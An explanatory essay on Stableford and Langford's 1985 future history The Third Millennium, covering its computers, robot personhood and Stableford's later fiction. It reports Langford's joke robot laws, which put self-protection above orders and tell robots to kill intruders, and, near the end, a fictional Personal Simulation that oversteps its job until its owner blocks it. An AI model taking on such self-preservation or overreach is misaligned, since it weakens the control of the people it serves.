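# Computers and artificial intelligence in Stableford and Langford's The Third Millennium

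## What is The Third Millennium, and how was it written?

Two British science fiction writers, Brian Stableford and David Langford, published *The Third Millennium: A History of the World, AD 2000–3000* in 1985. It is a future history, an account of imagined events written as if by a historian in the year 3000, and it covers ten centuries of war, plague, recovery, new kinds of human being and travel to the stars. The story includes artificial intelligence, but biology plays a much larger part in it.

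Stableford (1948–2024) had a degree in biology and a doctorate in sociology, which he taught from 1977 to 1988, according to his entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Langford (born 1953) earned a physics degree at Oxford and worked from 1975 to 1980 as a weapons physicist at Aldermaston, Britain's atomic weapons laboratory. He writes on his website that he then made his living as a freelance writer.

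The book looks like an illustrated history textbook, written in the past tense with mock photographs of the events it describes. Kirkus Reviews' 1985 review, *The Third Millennium*, singled out the pictures of a child playing outside Amundsen City, the new Antarctic headquarters of the United Nations, and of London half under water. A later anonymous reader, in encyclopedia.lol's *The Third Millennium*, was less impressed and thought almost all the pictures were stock photographs, some more convincing than others.

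Both British editions are out of print. The following account of the contents draws on Stableford and Langford's comments about the book, reviews from 1985, and that anonymous reader, who owns a copy. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *David Langford* page quotes a single sentence from the printed text, about mining robots.

### A packager's commission

The idea came from a book packager, a firm that commissions, edits and illustrates a book and then sells it to publishers. Stableford described the book's origin in an interview with the critic Cheryl Morgan for *Strange Horizons* magazine in March 2001. In 1983 several London packagers decided at about the same time that 1984, the year in which George Orwell's novel is set, would be a good time to sell books about the future. One of them, David Reynolds of Shuckburgh Reynolds, proposed a "history book" to Stableford covering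 the next hundred years. Stableford suggested that the next thousand might be more interesting.

Stableford was then a lecturer at Reading University. He had given up fiction in 1981 to concentrate on his academic career and was taking on commercial non-fiction as a sideline. Langford joined the project because one of the publishers Reynolds hoped to sell to complained that Stableford lacked the training to handle the physical sciences. He and Stableford had already written *The Science in Science Fiction* (1982) with Peter Nicholls.

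*A Load of Crystal Balls*, Langford's comic speech to the Novacon science fiction convention in 1985, describes how the two split the work. Stableford took sociology, biology, politics, economics and philosophy, while Langford took physics and, he claimed, science fiction conventions. *The Third Millennium*, a page on Langford's website, says more soberly that the book began as Stableford's, with a biological and sociological emphasis, and that Langford contributed chapters of related speculation on physics and technology. This division suggests that Langford covered computer hardware and Stableford covered the place of machines in society, but the speech does not say who wrote the pages on thinking machines.

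Stableford and Langford did not choose the pictures. By Langford's account, they first saw the illustrations and captions when a printer in Italy was already working on the final layout. One passage describes a fusion reactor failing undramatically, but the artist had illustrated it with an enormous fireball. Langford had about three minutes to fix the page, so he dictated a new caption over the telephone that explained the fireball as propaganda from an anti-nuclear group in 2091. In Langford's *Six and a Half Things You Didn't Know About Brian Stableford* (1991), both authors beg radio interviewers to ignore the pictures, captions, tables and maps. The piece is a comic sketch, but it is consistent with the earlier speech, and it is a reason to treat the captions as weak evidence of what either man thought about the future.

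### A thousand years in four periods

Constance L. Foster of Western Kentucky University, in a *Library Journal* review reprinted on Fantastic Fiction's page for *The Third Millennium*, named the book's four periods as crisis, recovery, transformation, and the creation of a new world. Foster gave no dates for them. The events that the authors and other reviewers mention fit easily into that order, but the boundaries between periods are partly guesswork.

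The crisis fills the 21st century and perhaps some of the 22nd. In 2011 Israel explodes a small nuclear device above the Libyan city of Sabha. More such weapons go off at intervals until New Year 2079, when Brazil attacks Argentina in what Langford decided would be the last nuclear skirmish. There are three genetically engineered plagues. The greenhouse effect melts the icecaps, and Japan sinks. The anonymous reader also describes an energy shortage, in which extracting fossil fuels takes nearly as much energy as they supply and societies live austerely until fusion power arrives.

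The same reader complained that the book has little about climate change, which is hard to reconcile with Langford's melted icecaps and the drowned London that Kirkus mentions. This matters because that reader is also the main source for the claim that the book has little about computers, and it is easier to be wrong about what a book leaves out than about what it includes.

The arms race ends during the recovery in the 22nd century, which Kirkus Reviews put down to "cool heads and a cold economy". Fusion feeds a worldwide grid with electricity too cheap to meter, according to the Los Angeles Times review of 24 November 1985. The United Nations, which at first lives on rents from farming the high seas, becomes a real power, but giant corporations eventually overtake it. Genetic engineering, the deliberate change of an organism's genes, takes over work once done by farmers and builders. Engineered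 bacteria put up buildings, artificial photosynthesis produces protein, and by 2100 people are eating the Jack Spratt Grass Chop, a meat substitute made from grass. Nobody wins the 2124 Olympics, because designers now tailor athletes to their sports and the contest has lost its point.

In the transformation, geneticists remake human beings more thoroughly. By 2485 there are merpeople with gills, flippers and an extra layer of fat. Other people are built for cold or weightlessness. Emortals have artificially extended lifespans but can still be killed. Some changes have no serious purpose. In the 26th century, geneticists bring back *Tyrannosaurus rex* as a vegetarian, which Langford defended by saying that people able to do it would probably find it fun.

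In the last centuries of the millennium, humans travel between the stars and meet aliens, who turn out to resemble the "starpeople" bred from humans. A new ice age begins. By 3000, according to Kirkus's summary, humanity has overcome its self-destructive urges and divided into several odd species that live together in peace.

The book gives its early centuries much more space than its later ones. The Los Angeles Times reviewer counted about 160 of the 224 pages on the first 400 years, which leaves about 64 for the remaining 600, and found the later centuries considerably vaguer. The anonymous reader places the section on the advent of artificial intelligence among the later parts of the book, where each century gets fewer pages.

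According to Stableford, an argument about biology and prudence holds the sequence together. He and Langford agreed that a near-future ecological catastrophe was inevitable and that wars with atomic and biological weapons were very likely, and they looked for a way that lasting peace might follow. Disaster would convince people that the planet's ecology had to be managed as a whole. Genetic engineering would make this feasible, and would also lengthen human life so much that long-term planning became, as he told Morgan, "an existential necessity". Morgan took this to mean that people look after the planet better if they expect to live long enough to suffer for neglecting it.

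The obvious weakness in this argument is that long life gives each person a reason to be cautious but doesn't by itself make rival states or firms cooperate. Someone with centuries to lose might equally well seize what he could and defend it. The typescript may have answered this objection.

### Speculation, not prediction

Stableford said that he and Langford decided at the outset to be as optimistic as they could. When a Radio Oxford interviewer accused them of wishful thinking, Langford gave a more practical reason. He said that a history that has to reach the year 3000 cannot let civilisation collapse in the first fifty years, unless it is to spend the other 950 on survivors eating bats. He joked that the contract specified nine more centuries, so the world had to survive each doomsday weapon. Stableford's kind of optimism needs an argument to support it, while Langford's was needed to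 have a book at all, so humanity's survival in the book is no evidence that either man expected it.

Stableford and Langford both insisted that they were speculating, not predicting. Langford said they repeated this to the packagers for hours. But according to the jacket of the American edition, they "believe we can" predict the next thousand years. Others also presented the book as a forecast or as non-fiction. A library catalogue entry for Stableford and Langford (1985), *The Third Millennium*, describes two scientists who "forecast" the coming millennium from present knowledge, and the bibliographic site Author Wars lists the American edition from Knopf under non-fiction. Foster, however, recommended it to libraries as a new concept of science fiction, and the science fiction press also treated it as part of the genre. Geoff Ryman reviewed it for *Vector*, according to an issue index published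 in that magazine (Cross, 2011), and David Pringle reviewed it for *Interzone*, according to Author Wars' entry for that review.

Langford acknowledged that the disclaimer was partly a dodge. He cited Cheat the Prophet, a game in G. K. Chesterton's novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill* in which the public listens politely to clever men's forecasts, waits for the men to die, and then does something else. He said the safest course for a prophet was not to play, "or at least, pretend not to play". He also admitted to taking safe options, such as making the climate hotter early in the millennium and colder at the end.

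So the disclaimer protects the book against only one sort of complaint. The anonymous reader objects that the United States and the Soviet Union last for hundreds more years in the book, which would be a plain failure in a forecast but is less serious in a speculation. But a speculation that covers a thousand years still has to show how one event leads to another, and the harshest reviewer of 1985 thought the book failed to do that.

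### The reviews and the missing 25,000 words

Kirkus Reviews liked the book, calling it crafty, inventive and one of the year's most peculiar, with an "upbeat and progressive" viewpoint.

The Los Angeles Times reviewer described the book as a series of technological developments with a tacked-on political history that sounded like a parody of an encyclopedia. The reviewer argued that people outside laboratories act far more on moral, religious, economic and political ideas than on technical ones, and that the book hardly reflects this. The reviewer's best example was farming. The history names the researchers who developed artificial photosynthesis one by one, place by place, though none of them matters again. It then takes from about 2282 into the 2290s for anyone to notice that the new systems suffer in bad weather and that starlings peck holes in them. The reviewer thought peasants would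 have spotted either problem in minutes, but enforced monoculture had already eliminated a billion of them, and the book treated this as a purely technical choice. The reviewer did credit the book with giving a sense of thinking on a time scale suited to human survival, and had some praise for its jokes.

The reviewer's diagnosis was partly wrong. It blamed the authors' scientific training and described Stableford as a man who had studied biology. He had, but he also had a doctorate in sociology, worked as a sociologist, and handled the book's politics and economics, so ignorance of the social sciences is a poor explanation for whatever is missing.

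Stableford gave another one, though not in reply to that review. He told Morgan that Reynolds cut about 25,000 words from the typescript, including everything with "the faintest resemblance to an explanation", and that Langford then had to write 23 extra jokes to fill the space. Langford's 1985 speech broadly supports him. In it, Langford said the packager asked for light relief in one of Stableford's chapters and struck out a harmless line about a place called "Thatchertown (formerly Sellafield)". But Langford did not mention the 25,000 words, and Reynolds's side is missing, so the figure rests on the memory of Stableford, who was aggrieved and speaking sixteen years later.

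If the figure is even roughly right, the cuts would explain much of what the Los Angeles Times disliked. A history that has lost its explanations and gained jokes will read much as that reviewer described it, as a procession of details connected only by chronology. The cuts may also have affected Kirkus's summary, which attributes the end of the arms race to good sense and a weak economy. Stableford himself attributes lasting peace to ecology and long life, which that sentence doesn't mention. Paladin's 1988 paperback does not seem to have restored the material, since in 2001 Stableford was still describing his subsequent career as an attempt to get those "murdered explanations" on record.

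However, the cuts are not a defence against the reviewer's main objection, which is that technology drives the book's history. Nobody can tell without the missing pages whether they dealt with parties, churches and markets or with more biology. The argument that Stableford said he and Langford were making also starts with technology, because people become prudent as a result of what genetic engineering does to their bodies. Restoring every word might have made the book much better at explaining how technology drives its history, but the reviewer could still have made the same objection.

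## What does the book expect of computers and automation?

Technology drives the history in *The Third Millennium*, but it is seldom computer technology. The authors and their reviewers mention only a handful of computing devices in the book, and give dates for very few of them. Stableford and Langford began work on the book during a home computer boom, and at least Langford had grown tired of predictions about where it would lead.

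### Computers as they looked in 1985

In 1983 Commodore, an American manufacturer, reached a billion dollars in gross sales and sold more computers than any two of its rivals combined, according to *A Computer for Every Home?* (2013), an article on the history of the market. Langford told his convention audience in November 1985 that pundits in 1982 had graphed the market and concluded that by that month the British would have 38.61 home computers each, and so would their goldfish. He called the method Spot the Trend. His other example was the designer Buckminster Fuller, who supposed that if the world economy kept growing by at least 4% a year, everyone would eventually be able to afford a personal space shuttle. Langford was joking about the goldfish, but he had a real complaint about people who assume that a few good years will continue indefinitely.

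One of the book's pictures shows computer storage media through the ages, with a caption that refers to tape cassettes, disks and bubble memory. Many home users in 1985 loaded their programs from audio cassettes. Bubble memory, which holds data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film, was a newer technology that some manufacturers had hoped would replace disks. When Langford saw the photograph, the bubble memory looked like a large ball bearing and the disk was a 45 rpm pop single, so he made the packager telex a correction to the printers in Milan. All three media existed before the millennium began. But it was the packager's picture, so it is little evidence of what either author expected computers to become.

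### The devices

The book's self-driving car is the "Tiger-Dream Machine", from a company called Ford Autocar. The name sounds like marketing, which suggests a privately owned car rather than public transport. No reviewer says when it goes on sale or how it navigates. The Los Angeles Times reviewer listed electric cars among the book's "familiar near-future items" but did not say whether they drove themselves.

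Foster's review for librarians mentions "computerized infantrymen", also without a date. The phrase could mean robots that fight on foot or human soldiers who carry computers. The arms race ends in the 22nd century, so the infantrymen probably come before that, though this is a guess.

Holographic video, which seems to be three-dimensional television, is a little easier to date. The Los Angeles Times reviewer listed it with the near-future items too, and Kirkus Reviews enjoyed a mock advertisement for a "3-V" show about Deathwish Hehir, a 24th-century adventuress. If 3-V is the same invention, people still watch it in her lifetime or later.

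*The Times* of London has an electronic edition, which Langford mentioned for its headline on the opening of the Channel Tunnel, "CONTINENT NO LONGER CUT OFF". This reverses an old joke about a British newspaper reporting that fog in the Channel had cut off the Continent. The history starts in 2000, so the tunnel presumably opens after that. Langford did not explain how the newspaper reaches its readers.

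The book's most ambitious device appears in the 28th century, when people can acquire information by direct brain transfer, without reading, though reading also survives. Langford used this passage to get rid of some journalists. The local papers in Reading, where Stableford lectured, wanted to know what the book predicted for the town. The book mentioned Reading only on the back flap, in the note about Stableford's job, so by Langford's account the reporters had to settle for the news that "Reading still survives" in the 28th century. The town's name rhymes with "wedding", so the pun works only in print, with a capital R.

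Direct brain transfer is only a probable example of computing, because Langford did not say how it works. It sounds like a computer wired to a head, but biologists in this book can give people gills, and they might equally well have done it with a drug or an extra organ.

### Work, war and government

Mining is the only industry in which the book certainly has robots, since the one sentence that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes from it is about mining robots. Langford also described a section on industry in free fall, where a device called the Martin Hoare Infinite Fermenter makes alcohol, but he did not say who or what runs the plant. None of the reviewers mentions automated factories or offices, or people losing their jobs to computers. The greatest loss of livelihoods they describe is the elimination of a billion peasants, caused by enforced monoculture.

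Research seems to remain a human job. Two of the scientists who develop artificial photosynthesis, some time before 2282, are Tamlyn and Jory, who work in Florida and California. Langford said that a team led by "two happily married chaps" invents the interstellar drive. Computers may well have helped both groups, but no one reports that a machine made either discovery.

The wars that the authors and reviewers describe involve nuclear bombs and engineered germs much more than computers. Apart from the infantrymen, the nearest thing to automated warfare is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight, which would have needed computers to track the missiles and aim the weapons. Langford said the book compares it unfavourably with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went round in 1940. He expected this to annoy the American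 science fiction writers Greg Benford and Jerry Pournelle. The comparison doesn't show that he distrusted the computers in particular, since the Maginot Line's failure had nothing to do with computers.

In the book, power passes from states to the United Nations and then to corporations, but no reviewer mentions a computer planning an economy, counting votes or watching citizens. This is a little surprising, because a packager commissioned the book to profit from the year 1984, and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is full of screens that watch people. Reviewers had only a few hundred words each, and may simply have preferred to write about other subjects, such as the merpeople.

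Most of the economic change in the book comes from fusion power and genetic engineering, which provide cheap electricity, protein and buildings. Living things light the windowless houses: "Internal bioluminescence was generally preferred to sunlight." Some people have fingernails that tell the time. Writers who started from electronics would probably have used a lamp and a microchip instead. The Los Angeles Times reviewer called bioengineering the book's new panacea, because whenever a problem vexes people, they create an organism to deal with it, such as a super-fish called Moby Cod.

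If automation means work done without workers, the book has a good deal of it, more than a list of its computers would suggest. Most of it is biological. Bacteria that put up a building, for example, could replace bricklayers as thoroughly as robots could. No reviewer mentions what the bricklayers would do afterwards.

### Does the book neglect computing?

An anonymous reader who went back to the book some thirty years after first finding it in a library thought it made very little of the future of computing and digital networks. The reader also considered 1985 a profoundly bad year to predict the future.

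The reader seems to be right about networks. The car and the holographic video need no connection between users. The electronic *Times* has to reach its readers somehow, but it is still an old newspaper delivered in a new way. Nobody reports that the book contains anything like strangers writing to one another, shopping from home or looking things up in a shared store of knowledge, though direct brain transfer in the 28th century might do the last of these.

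The complaint that the book says "very little" about computing in general is harder to accept. The book has conversing machines, and its driverless cars and mining robots depend on computers. The same reader's doubtful complaint about climate change is another reason for caution. On the other hand, Kirkus Reviews thought in 1985 that the book gave every imaginable human activity its due, yet its summary didn't mention computers. "Very little" is probably a fair description of the book's emphasis, although the book does include some computing.

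The packager's cuts might explain some of this, since they could have removed an account of how computers changed society along with the other explanations. But Stableford wrote in an essay, *Biotechnology and Speculative Fiction*, that the book's underlying argument had come through relatively unimpaired. If computers had been central to that argument, more about them should have survived the cuts.

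Stableford's training as a biologist and sociologist may be part of the explanation. Training is a poor explanation for Langford, who was supposed to supply the physical sciences and knew more about small computers than most people who were then predicting their future. He had adapted and slightly expanded Charles Platt's 1984 guide to home computers for British readers, a book that mixed plain explanation with mockery of the industry's hype, according to the publisher's page for a reissue, Platt and Langford's *Micromania* (2022). By October 1986 he was also selling software to owners of Amstrad word processors, as he wrote in the first of his magazine columns for them (*PCW Plus "Langford" Columns, 1986*). In 1988 he spent an evening writing a computer virus to see whether it could be done, and found it "horribly easy".

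What Langford knew may have put him off. In January 1988, in *PCW Plus "Langford" Columns, 1988*, he mocked the idea that everyone would soon work from a country cottage by modem, a device that sends data down a telephone line. His target was Norman Macrae's *The 2024 Report*, in which a typical worker on the Isle of Arran keys figures into a computer in Saudi Arabia. Langford asked where the figures came from. If they reached Arran by post, the system was less modern than it looked, and if they arrived on another terminal, there was no reason to send them through Arran. He had also watched his software send one 128-character block 63 times over British Telecom's lines without it once arriving intact.

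He then calculated that sending a novel of 600,000 characters at 300 bits a second, or 37.5 characters a second, would take well over 44 hours. This was wrong by a factor of ten. The correct figure is about four and a half hours, which would still have meant an expensive telephone call but could have finished overnight. The column came out more than two years after the book, so it can't prove what he thought while writing it, but it does show that a man who knew computers well could look at the British telephone system and see no great future for networks.

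The following month Langford also gave a literary explanation, without saying whether it applied to him. He wrote that few science fiction writers saw the potential of a home terminal until terminals were everywhere, because walking, talking, menacing robots made better drama.

The best explanation for the book's priorities is that Stableford chose them. In his essay he said he set out to make advances in biotechnology the "foundation-stones" of the good society of 3000. He was following the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who argued in 1923 that biological inventions would remake human life and that people would at first see each one as a perversion. Stableford thought science fiction had proved Haldane right by treating biotechnology almost entirely as a source of monsters. Stories that joined people to machines, or copied minds into them, were already popular, and he found it ironic that readers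 were more comfortable with these than with changes to living flesh. He therefore had little reason to give computers more space. He had also ghost-written the biotechnology chapters of *The 2024 Report*, the book whose telecommuters Langford laughed at.

### The expectations in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Ford did not build the business that its namesake has in the book, and in 2022 it stopped backing the self-driving venture Argo AI. The Tiger-Dream Machine's launch date is missing, so the prediction is hard to judge. A launch in 2030 would be close, but one in 2300 would be far too late. The electronic *Times* was a safer prediction. The newspaper has been online since the 1990s, and the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, six years before the book's history begins.

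The book's larger error is about how many people would use computers, and how soon. More than a billion people now use AI, mostly over the kind of network that the book hardly mentions, while the book places artificial intelligence in its later, vaguer centuries. Reading has remained as important as Stableford and Langford expected, since chatbots still give most of their answers in writing. The forecasters of 1982 also look less foolish than they did when Langford made his joke. People in Britain don't need 38.61 computers each, but most adults there now carry a phone far more powerful than anything Commodore was selling.

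## How do thinking machines become persons in the book?

In *The Third Millennium*, people build several artificial intelligences that can talk, but the law accepts none of them as a person until one has a full body. This account comes from a single sentence in the anonymous reader's short review. The reader called the early machines "talking heads" and thought the book was getting sillier by this point.

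The review gives no dates, names or legal reasoning, and doesn't specify whether a court, a parliament or the United Nations made the decision. A talking head might be a face on a screen, a mechanical head on a bench, or just a program that holds conversations.

The reader also does not specify what kind of person the machine becomes. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as having its own rights and duties. A company is a legal person, though it usually has fewer rights than a human being. The machine probably gets a status closer to a human being's, because a lack of legs would be no reason to deny it the status of a company.

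### The robot who reads Dostoevsky

In his 1985 convention speech, Langford described another of the book's thinking machines, a depressed humanoid robot who reads a lot of Dostoevsky and becomes suicidal. He said that "in a heroic bid for realism" the robot is not called Marvin, acknowledging its resemblance to the gloomy robot of that name in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He didn't say which novels the robot reads. *Demons* would suit it, because its character Kirillov shoots himself to prove that his will is free, but the book may mention Dostoevsky only because he is gloomy.

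This could be the same machine that the law accepts. Both have humanlike bodies, and the book gives the later centuries so few pages that it seems more likely to describe one notable robot than two. Isaac Asimov had also already joined the two ideas in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which a robot gradually replaces his parts with organic ones and the authorities declare him human only after he has arranged to die. Stableford and Langford knew the story by the time they and the critic John Clute signed the *Robots* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which discusses it.

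On the other hand, Langford did not mention the law, and the anonymous reader did not mention a suicide, which is a strange thing to forget. Their accounts don't settle whether the robot was already a person. This makes some difference to the story, because an owner could have a suicidal machine repaired, while a robot that was already a person would have a better claim to be left alone or treated by a doctor.

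Different authors may have written the two passages. Stableford handled politics and philosophy, so a ruling on personhood sounds like his work, and the joke about Marvin sounds like Langford's. But the packager also had Langford add jokes to Stableford's work, and an account of building the machines would fit just as well in Langford's technology chapters.

Their earlier book with Peter Nicholls weakly suggests Stableford as the source. FantLab's contents list, *The Science in Science Fiction*, credits the book's sixteen-page chapter "Intelligent Machines" to Nicholls and Stableford. According to the credits, Langford wrote four of the twelve chapters but no part of that one. Stableford had therefore written about machine intelligence at some length before 1985. The credits don't show which pages of the chapter Stableford wrote or whether he thought a thinking machine needs a body.

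### Why build a robot in human shape?

Langford thought the human shape was pretty inefficient for a robot. He joked that it did not always work well for humans either, since his own "inertial guidance system" had developed faults at three o'clock that morning.

Langford defended the humanoid robot with a theory from John Sladek, the American satirist who wrote *Roderick* (1980), about an orphaned robot trying to get by in a hostile world. As Langford reported it, science fiction is full of humanoid robots because its fans deeply want to create artificial people, and for now they can do so only by having babies. Sladek's theory was that people will build humanoid robots as soon as they can because the idea is fun.

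The practical case against such robots dates back at least to 1943, when Anthony Boucher argued in two stories for "usuform" robots, machines shaped to suit their work. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes, real assembly-line robots are built for specific functions. Langford accepted this. He defended such robots in the same way as the vegetarian *Tyrannosaurus*, which he admitted had no particular economic justification.

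Fun is a poor reason to staff a mine with humanoid robots, though it is enough for somebody to build one or for rich people to own a few. Companies that make humanoid robots today usually argue that stairs, doors and tools already fit the human body, a more practical reason that Langford did not use.

Sladek's theory may also help explain the legal story, though Langford didn't make the connection. If people want artificial people, a talking head gives them only part of what they want, and they might be much more willing to welcome a machine that can walk.

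### Robots that obey and robots that kill

A suicidal robot would break Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the most famous rules in robot fiction. Asimov worked them out with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and they emerged in his stories from 1941 onwards. *Robots* (1985), a non-fiction book by Asimov and Karen Frenkel, sets them out in full. Langford wrote his own version and predicted that it would eventually come into force instead, but he told the convention that he had been unable to sneak it into *The Third Millennium*.

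| | Asimov's laws, in paraphrase | Langford's laws, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| First | Do not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. | Do not harm authorised government staff, but kill intruders. |
| Second | Obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. | Obey authorised staff, unless their orders conflict with the Third Law. |
| Third | Protect yourself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law. | Protect yourself with lethal weapons, because robots are very expensive. |

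Asimov put the robot's own survival last, below human safety and human orders. Langford moved it above orders because of cost, and limited the rule against harming people to those with a pass. He had spent five years at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where access was presumably restricted to authorised personnel.

Clarke, a writer on information technology, quotes Asimov as saying that he soon tired of stories in which robots were created and "destroyed their creator". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction questions this account and finds little fear of robots in the stories published around the time Asimov began. Robots were often sympathetic by then, and some sacrificed themselves for humans.

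No account of *The Third Millennium* mentions machines turning on people, although murderous robots were back in fashion by 1985, at least in the cinema, where *The Terminator* had appeared the year before. The Los Angeles Times reviewer's list of the book's disasters includes no robot revolt, and the Kirkus reviewer mentioned no threat from machines. Both reviews were short, so these omissions don't prove that the book has no such revolt. The anonymous reader's omission is better evidence, because that reader does describe a takeover, in which "incels", men who resent having no sexual partners, briefly seize Mars. A reader who remembered that would probably have remembered robots doing the same.

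The closest these accounts come to a dangerous machine is the "computerized infantrymen" that Foster mentioned. If they are robots, they presumably kill because somebody orders them to, which is also the danger in Langford's joke laws. The suicidal robot threatens only itself. So the book is probably not a warning about machines, although it describes plenty that people might do with bombs and germs.

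Neither set of laws would suit a machine that is legally a person, because both would require it to obey almost any order, which would make it a slave. The word "robot", which Karel Čapek introduced in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and he meant his robots partly as a comment on slavery.

### Minds, bodies and rights

The reported story supports the claim that people need to see a body before they will give a mind rights. It does not support the claim that a mind needs a body in order to think, because the talking heads are already artificial intelligences when the law refuses to accept them. Having a body changes the machine's legal position, but nobody reports that it makes the machine any cleverer.

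The claim about thinking had respectable supporters. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested giving a machine sense organs and then teaching it, as Powers (2020) recalls in a paper on robot intelligence in *Science + Fiction*. Turing thought training on something abstract, such as chess, might also work, and wanted to try both.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave bodies a larger role. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) he wrote that the best robots of the day cost as much as houses and had the intelligence of insects. He expected mass-produced robots to improve over four generations of about ten years each, taking on more physical work, and to surpass humans in mind and body in about fifty years.

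Language models learned to converse, write programs and do mathematics without bodies, so at least these kinds of thinking don't require one. Their success makes the book's talking heads look less like a detour than they would have if Moravec's robots had succeeded. A machine may still need a body to feel pain or fear, and it may need to feel something before it deserves rights. A robot that despairs after getting a body would be a good way to ask whether this is so, if the book does raise the question.

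The claim about rights is harder to test, because people see a mind in almost anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), the law professor Simon Chesterman describes Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' typed remarks back into questions. Some users insisted that it had understood them, even after they learned how it worked. They believed this although Eliza had no face or body, but nobody proposed giving it the right to vote.

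In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, which Chesterman describes as "essentially a chatbot with a face". This looks very like the book's story, except that Sophia had only a head and upper body until it got legs the following year. Also in 2017, an online system with the persona of a seven-year-old boy and no body received "residency" in Tokyo. Chesterman calls both cases gimmicks, and he is surely right, so they are weak evidence of what a court would require.

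Law has long accepted persons without bodies. In 1819 the US Supreme Court called a corporation an artificial being, invisible and intangible, and temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have legal personality. The book's giant corporations are such persons, and they eventually overtake the United Nations and run the world, yet a talking machine must gain arms and legs to be accepted as a person. Stableford and Langford may have intended the irony, but nobody reports that they pointed it out.

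A talking head might even have avoided the problem by becoming a company, which would have been cheaper than getting a body. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would allow a person to create a company, add an AI as a member and then resign, leaving no humans in it. Chesterman thinks this is a somewhat tortured reading of the law.

Still, a body has a legal advantage, because it gives a court a single thing to summon. A company normally acts through human beings, whom a court can question and if necessary send to prison. A program may be running in a hundred places at once, and it is hard to know which copy has the rights and which one committed the crime. A body solves only part of this problem, since somebody could copy the program into a second one, but this is a more sensible argument for a body than sentiment.

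Other writers of the 1980s suggested different tests. Robert Freitas argued in *The Legal Rights of Robots* (1985) that a robot should count as a person if it was aware of itself, spoke English and could recognise moral choices. These criteria are mental, so a sufficiently intelligent machine that could talk but had no body might have met them. Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah were more cynical in *The Rights of Robots* (1988). They predicted that robots would get rights only when this strengthened the capitalist system, most likely during a crisis that made the law unpredictable. In a world run by corporations, this seems a more likely route to personhood than gaining legs.

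Whether the anonymous reader was right to call the idea silly depends on what Stableford and Langford meant by it. The objection is fair if they thought that having a body made a machine a person, but the story is quite believable if they meant that human beings would be silly and shallow enough to think so. Lawyers use the term "android fallacy" for the mistake of treating a robot as a person because it looks like one. The packager's cuts may have made the book's meaning harder to see.

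### Bodies and the law in 2026

The book got the order of events right. Language models without bodies came first, and companies then adapted them to control robots, including humanoid ones. In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a robot-control model built on its language model Gemini 2.0. Engineers could adapt it to Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik. But for these models, unlike for the machine in the book, a body is more like a tool than a self, because one model can operate many robots at once while answering questions for people who have never seen any of them.

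The law has mostly moved away from accepting AI as a person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting it personhood, and the UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that only a human being could be named as an inventor on a patent. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for work on a status of "electronic persons", so that advanced robots could be responsible for damage they caused, but by 2020 it had decided that AI did not need legal personality. Chesterman agrees with these refusals. He accepts that most states could create such a status, but thinks that the gaps in responsibility are often exaggerated and that owners would use electronic persons to avoid paying for harm. Chesterman (2026) adds that superintelligence, if it arrives, may force lawyers to rethink what law is. But Jaynes (2019) defends legal protection and citizenship for AI, and finds it surprising that lawmakers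 have done so little to protect "our silicon brainchildren". His example, Sophia, has a body, but the Idaho and Utah laws would still deny it personhood.

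## What did Stableford's later fiction do with thinking machines?

Stableford kept setting fiction in the future of *The Third Millennium* until at least 2002, and its thinking machines became much more important over that time. In *The Omega Expedition*, the last novel of the series he built on it, they are a power in the solar system and may go to war. These stories and novels are good evidence of how Stableford's ideas developed, but he wrote them without Langford and changed the history as he went, so they aren't evidence of what the 1985 book contains or what Langford believed.

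### From history book to novels

Stableford saw his later career as an attempt to publish the arguments the packager had cut. He didn't mention machine minds when he described those arguments to Morgan, so their growing role in his fiction probably came from a newer interest rather than from material cut from the typescript.

Stableford began in 1986 with "And He Not Busy Being Born", a mock biography in the tradition of Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, the 1888 novel whose hero falls asleep and wakes in a utopia. The middle of the story summarises the history in *The Third Millennium*. More mock biographies followed, including a first version of *Mortimer Gray's History of Death* that was too unconventional to sell. A later version appeared in *Asimov's* magazine in April 1995 and received a Nebula nomination.

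This encouraged him to plan six novels. Every science fiction publisher in Britain turned the plan down, but David Hartwell, an editor at the American firm Tor, bought the books one or two at a time. Hartwell started with *Inherit the Earth* (1998), partly because it looked most like an ordinary thriller, so the series came out in the wrong order. The story begins with *The Cassandra Complex*, which appeared fourth. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's summary of the novels covers plague, climate change, overpopulation, long life and starships but not machine minds, which probably reflects Stableford's priorities.

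Stableford called the future in these books an updated version of the old one. The 1995 novella keeps the United Nations in Amundsen City, Brazil's attack on Argentina in 2079, and the start of a new ice age. But its narrator publishes his work over a network and collects a fee when people read it, whereas the anonymous reader of the 1985 book found very little in it about digital networks. The novella also has tiny machines in everybody's body that repair injuries, an idea that K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* made popular in 1986, a year after *The Third Millennium* came out.

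### Mortimer Gray's machines

Mortimer Gray is an emortal historian, born in 2871, who takes 174 years to publish a ten-volume history of humanity's war against death. Machines do his chores, and for most of the story he pays them little attention.

In the 2980s, television interviewers keep asking Gray about the Thanatics, a cult of young people who kill themselves in public. He tires of this and hands all his calls to a Personal Simulation, a program that imitates him. With practice it becomes so clever and ambitious that it starts giving live interviews, in which it talks at length without saying anything of substance. Gray puts a block in its operating system, and his face disappears from the screen for half a century. The episode is a joke about publicity, but it also shows how much power people have over machines, since Gray needs no one's permission to silence a program that has outgrown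 its job.

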